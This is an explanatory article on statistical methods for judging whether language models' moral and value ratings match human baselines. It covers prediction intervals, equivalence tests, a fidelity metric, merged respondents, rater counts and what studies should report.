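*Random effects meta‐analysis* recommends reporting both intervals and interpreting them cautiously when studies are few and differ a lot. A prediction interval's 95% coverage is an average over many analyses, so any single interval may cover much less. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even when the average coverage is correct. An interval based on four samples is better treated as a rough guide than as a pass/fail test.

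### A non-significant gap is not alignment

Researchers sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat a gap that isn't statistically significant as evidence that a model matches people. But a study with few respondents can miss a large gap. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this mistake one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science and recommend equivalence testing instead.

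In the usual procedure, two one-sided tests, researchers first decide which gaps are too small to matter. Suppose they choose 0.3 points in either direction. They then test whether the data rule out a true gap of +0.3 or more, and separately whether the data rule out one of −0.3 or less. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the researchers can call the model and the baseline equivalent within 0.3 points. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −0.3 and +0.3.

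Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, distinguishes four outcomes when researchers combine an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test. The invented examples below assume that individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point and that we know the model's average precisely from repeated runs.

| Respondents | Gap | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.3? |
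|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.18 | no | yes |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.76 | yes | no |
| 625 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 | yes | yes |
| 44 | 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.45 | no | no |

The study with 44 respondents found no statistically significant difference, but it can't rule out a gap of 0.4 points. The study with 625 found a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter by the researchers' standard.

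Lakens gives an example from research on moral judgments. An early experiment found that people exposed to organic food judged others much more harshly. In a larger replication, the average judgment on a seven-point scale was 5.25 in the control group and 5.22 in the organic food group. An equivalence test of the replication ruled out a difference of more than 0.384 points in either direction, which is much more informative than "no significant effect".

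Narrow bounds require many people. Lakens calculates that two truly identical groups need 191 people each for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within bounds of 0.3 standard deviations, and 1,713 each for bounds of 0.1. Comparing people with a model requires about half as many people as one of these groups, because the model's average adds hardly any sampling error.

The choice of bounds largely determines the result. If researchers have no better basis for choosing them, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. For a human baseline, this would let researchers with small samples set wide bounds and declare almost any model aligned. Bounds can also be too strict. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests a typical margin of 0.01 for answers on a scale from 0 to 1. It applies this margin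 to effects, but for average ratings on the vignettes' scale it would be 0.04 points. By that standard, no two of the four human samples could be shown to be equivalent on loyalty, not even the American and Argentine ones, which both average 1.99.

The distance between human samples is a more sensible starting point. With a τ of 0.18, the true loyalty averages of two samples typically differ by about 0.25 points, so a model within 0.25 points of the overall average is no further from that average than two human samples typically are from each other. Researchers might still need a tighter bound if smaller errors would harm users.

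An equivalence test against a single panel, however, accounts only for that panel's sampling error. When the calculation includes differences between the four samples, the 90% interval for the loyalty average extends 0.22 points on either side of 2.12. To pass a test with bounds of 0.25, a model would have to average within about 0.03 points of 2.12. Four samples are therefore rarely enough to show that a model is close to the human average, although they can reveal a very unusual one.

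### Seventy-five models and 376 people

*Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) compared models with both a human average and individual people. On Prolific, 376 US residents rated the importance of 12 qualities in an AI system from 0 to 10, with two qualities for each of six priorities. Seventy-five models rated the same qualities ten times each. The people answered "as an AI user" and the models "as an AI model", so the tasks were not quite the same.

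| Priority | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and responsibility | 6.93 | 9.81 |
| Social good | 7.25 | 9.74 |
| Performance | 6.73 | 9.24 |
| Adaptive capacity | 7.46 | 9.04 |
| Relational integration | 6.88 | 8.83 |
| Agency (roughly, self-direction) | 3.55 | 1.79 |

Lau and colleagues subtracted each profile's own mean, so that a model wouldn't lose points just for giving high ratings, and then calculated

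fidelity = r × 1 / (1 + RMSE)

where *r* is the correlation between the two profiles and RMSE is the typical difference between them, in points. The correlation falls if the model's profile has a different shape, and the other factor falls if the contrasts are too large or too small. For the averages in the table, *r* is 0.98 and the RMSE is 1.56, so the fidelity is 0.98/2.56, or about 0.38.

The models' main fault was exaggerating the human pattern. People rated agency 3.5 points below the average of the other five priorities, whereas the models rated it 7.5 points below. Among the quarter of models with the lowest fidelity, the average gap was 8.9 points, even though their profiles correlated with the human one at 0.93. Newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the highest score (0.575), while GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 0.303.

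Lau and colleagues conclude that most models reproduced the human ordering of priorities, but the high correlation comes almost entirely from agency, which both people and models rated lowest. Without agency, the correlation between the average profiles falls from 0.98 to 0.04. People ranked adaptive capacity first, while the models ranked it fourth. The human averages for the other five priorities are close together, so their order is uncertain, but the data give little support for the claim that models rank them as people do.

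The researchers also scored each person against the average of all 376 people. The median person scored 0.317, and 56 of the 75 models scored higher. Lau and colleagues warn against concluding that these models are "more human than humans". They suggest that the models produce regular profiles that resemble the average, while individuals vary in their own ways.

A model is closer to a group's average rating than most of its members are whenever the model's error is smaller than the typical member's deviation. Suppose, as an extreme example, that half of a group rate honesty 10 and kindness 4, and the other half do the reverse. The average is 7 for each, so everyone is 3 points from the average on both values. A model that rates both 7 matches the average exactly, although nobody gave those ratings. In Lau and colleagues' data, individual ratings had standard deviations of 2.2 to 3.0 points,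 so a model could miss the average by a lot and still be closer to it than most people.

Comparing a model's average profile with the average of another group of people would be fairer. If researchers split the 376 people into random halves, the halves' averages would typically differ by no more than about 0.26 points, which implies a fidelity of nearly 0.8. The best model scored 0.575. So most models were closer to the average than the median person was, but all of them were much further from it than a second group from the same panel would probably have been. A group from a different panel might score lower than 0.8, but measuring how much lower would require a second survey.

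### What a merged respondent hides

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested whether changes to a moral dilemma affect people and models in the same way. The changes included replacing a stranger with a family member, describing someone's suffering vividly, and spelling out the benefits of breaking a rule. The study tested 22 models, gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, and merged the people's answers into a single "survey respondent".

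How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not predict how closely its judgments shifted with theirs when the dilemmas changed. GPT-4o-Mini matched the merged respondent's verdict on 65% of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35%, but OpenHermes's shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated more strongly with people's (0.61 versus 0.50).

But merging the answers into one respondent removes the information needed to judge these figures. If half the participants would break a rule and half wouldn't, the merged respondent counts as "ambiguous", just as a single hesitant person would. The study also has no second human group for comparison. If participants were spread evenly over four versions of each dilemma, about 33 people saw each version, and the shift for a single dilemma would have a standard error of up to 12 percentage points. The average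 human shift was only 8 to 12 points, depending on the change. Two groups of people might therefore correlate only weakly with each other, so a weak correlation for a model is hard to interpret.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with the full distribution of human choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney in 14 cases. Minority choices made up 17.31% of the human answers but only 0.24% to 6.19% of the answers from eight of the models. The models also rarely expressed indecision when they could choose to flip a coin. If the human answers were merged into one majority answer per case, a model that always made the majority's choice would score 100%, even though its answers would differ from the human distribution by 17 percentage points on average.

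The models may still resemble an individual person in this respect. Someone who always favours the younger patient is just as predictable, and much of the 17% comes from differences between people. The concentration matters more if hospitals in many places consult the same model, because one choice could then replace a range of human choices.

On the most divisive of Russo's real-life dilemmas, which came from Reddit, the share of people who found an act acceptable differed by about 0.34 from the share of GPT models' runs that did. The study doesn't report how much two groups of people would differ, but we can estimate it roughly. Each dilemma had about 32 human judgments, and two groups of 32 people drawn from an evenly divided public would differ by about 0.10 on average. The gap between the models and people is more than three times that, so sampling error cannot explain it.

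Much of the gap could come from models giving the same verdict every time. A model that always sides with the majority is off by 0.05 when 95% of people agree and by 0.45 when 55% do. Models also used a narrower range of values to explain their verdicts. Ten values made up 81.6% of those models mentioned, while the ten most common human values made up 35.2% of those people mentioned. Comparing only majority verdicts would miss both differences.

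### More items or more raters

To compare distributions, researchers need enough answers to each question. If 60% of the public think an act is wrong, a majority of five raters will say the opposite about a third of the time, and the share of raters who think it is wrong will typically be off by 22 percentage points. With 100 raters, the typical error is 5 points. But on a fixed budget, researchers who use more raters per question can ask fewer questions.

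Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, using simulations based on real ratings, such as ratings of how toxic a comment is. They simulated one model that answered just as people do and another that was slightly worse, then checked whether a significance test could tell them apart. When they scored models by the difference between average ratings, they needed at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items, and up to 100 could be worthwhile. When they counted the items on which each model was closer to people, adding items helped more.

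For questions with categories instead of numerical ratings, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough, usually with more than ten raters per item. This held for at least one measure in each dataset, but not for every measure. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of this work for Google Research, advises adding items to test agreement with the majority and adding raters to capture the range of opinion.

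These figures may be too optimistic because they treat every rating as independent, although one person usually rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) kept track of who gave each rating. For a dataset in which the same people rated batches of comments, the number of ratings needed to compare two models' accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The American vignette study has more ratings per item than usual but the same problem, because each person rated several vignettes.

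All of this research concerns sampling error, and Homan and colleagues note that their method doesn't account for unrepresentative samples. Researchers planning a baseline study should also decide how many sources to use. If the standard deviation is 0.9 points within samples and τ, the standard deviation between samples, is 0.18, one panel of 1,600 people gives a loyalty average with a typical error of √(0.18² + 0.9²/1,600), or 0.18 points. Four unrelated panels of 400 people each reduce that error to √(0.18²/4 + 0.9²/1,600), or 0.09 points.

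### Does a wide human range excuse everything?

People disagree so much that almost any model will resemble some group. A developer could keep adding samples from very different places until the range of answers included its model's. The samples that set this range should therefore all represent the target population. If a model is meant to reflect American adults, matching a sample from Argentina doesn't show that it does.

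Even when the human range is wide, researchers can run more demanding tests, such as comparing individual items. With four human samples, a fifth from the same kind of source would fall outside the range of the other four on about 40% of items, because each of the five is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. That is six or seven of the 16 loyalty vignettes, so a model that fell outside the range on 14 would need an explanation, even if its average looked normal. A strict human sample can also fall outside the range on many vignettes, because it will be strict on many at once. Researchers should therefore also leave out each human sample in turn and test it as if it were the model.

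Researchers can also compare groups within each sample. Suppose liberals average 1.8 on loyalty and conservatives average 2.4 in every sample, and the model averages 1.8. The model's average is inside the prediction interval for a new sample, but it matches the liberal average and is 0.6 below the conservative average every time.

The direction of the errors also matters, because several small differences can form a pattern. A model could match the highest of the four human averages on care, fairness and liberty, and the lowest on loyalty, authority and sanctity. It would then be within the human range on all six foundations, but its average for the first three would be 0.66 points higher than for the other three. In the human samples, this gap ranges from 0.15 points in Peru to 0.48 in Argentina, so the model would have a stronger liberal pattern than any of them. Errors in one direction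 can also be more harmful than errors in the other, for example if a model that advises managers is consistently too lenient about spying on staff.

### What a study should report

Readers can apply these tests only if researchers publish enough detail. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked how papers on computer-generated text described their human evaluations. They reviewed 284 papers by hand and more than 1,800 others with the help of a language model, and often could not tell what researchers had measured or who had provided the judgments. A study that compares a model's values with people's should report at least:

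- the target population, and how each human sample was recruited, screened and weighted;
- the exact questions, instructions and answer options for people and for the model, including translations, the model's version and the number of runs;
- the number of people, the number of ratings per item, and how many items each person rated;
- the full distribution of answers to each item, with individual answers where privacy allows;
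- the model's distance from each human sample, next to the distances between those samples and between random halves of each;
- a confidence interval for the average and, with enough samples, τ and a prediction interval;
- the size of gap that the researchers consider too small to matter, chosen before they saw the results, with their reason for choosing it;
- results by item and by group, with the direction of each difference.

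A study with only one panel can't report distances between samples, but it can publish the individual answers and the distance between random halves of the panel, so that other researchers can add a second sample later.
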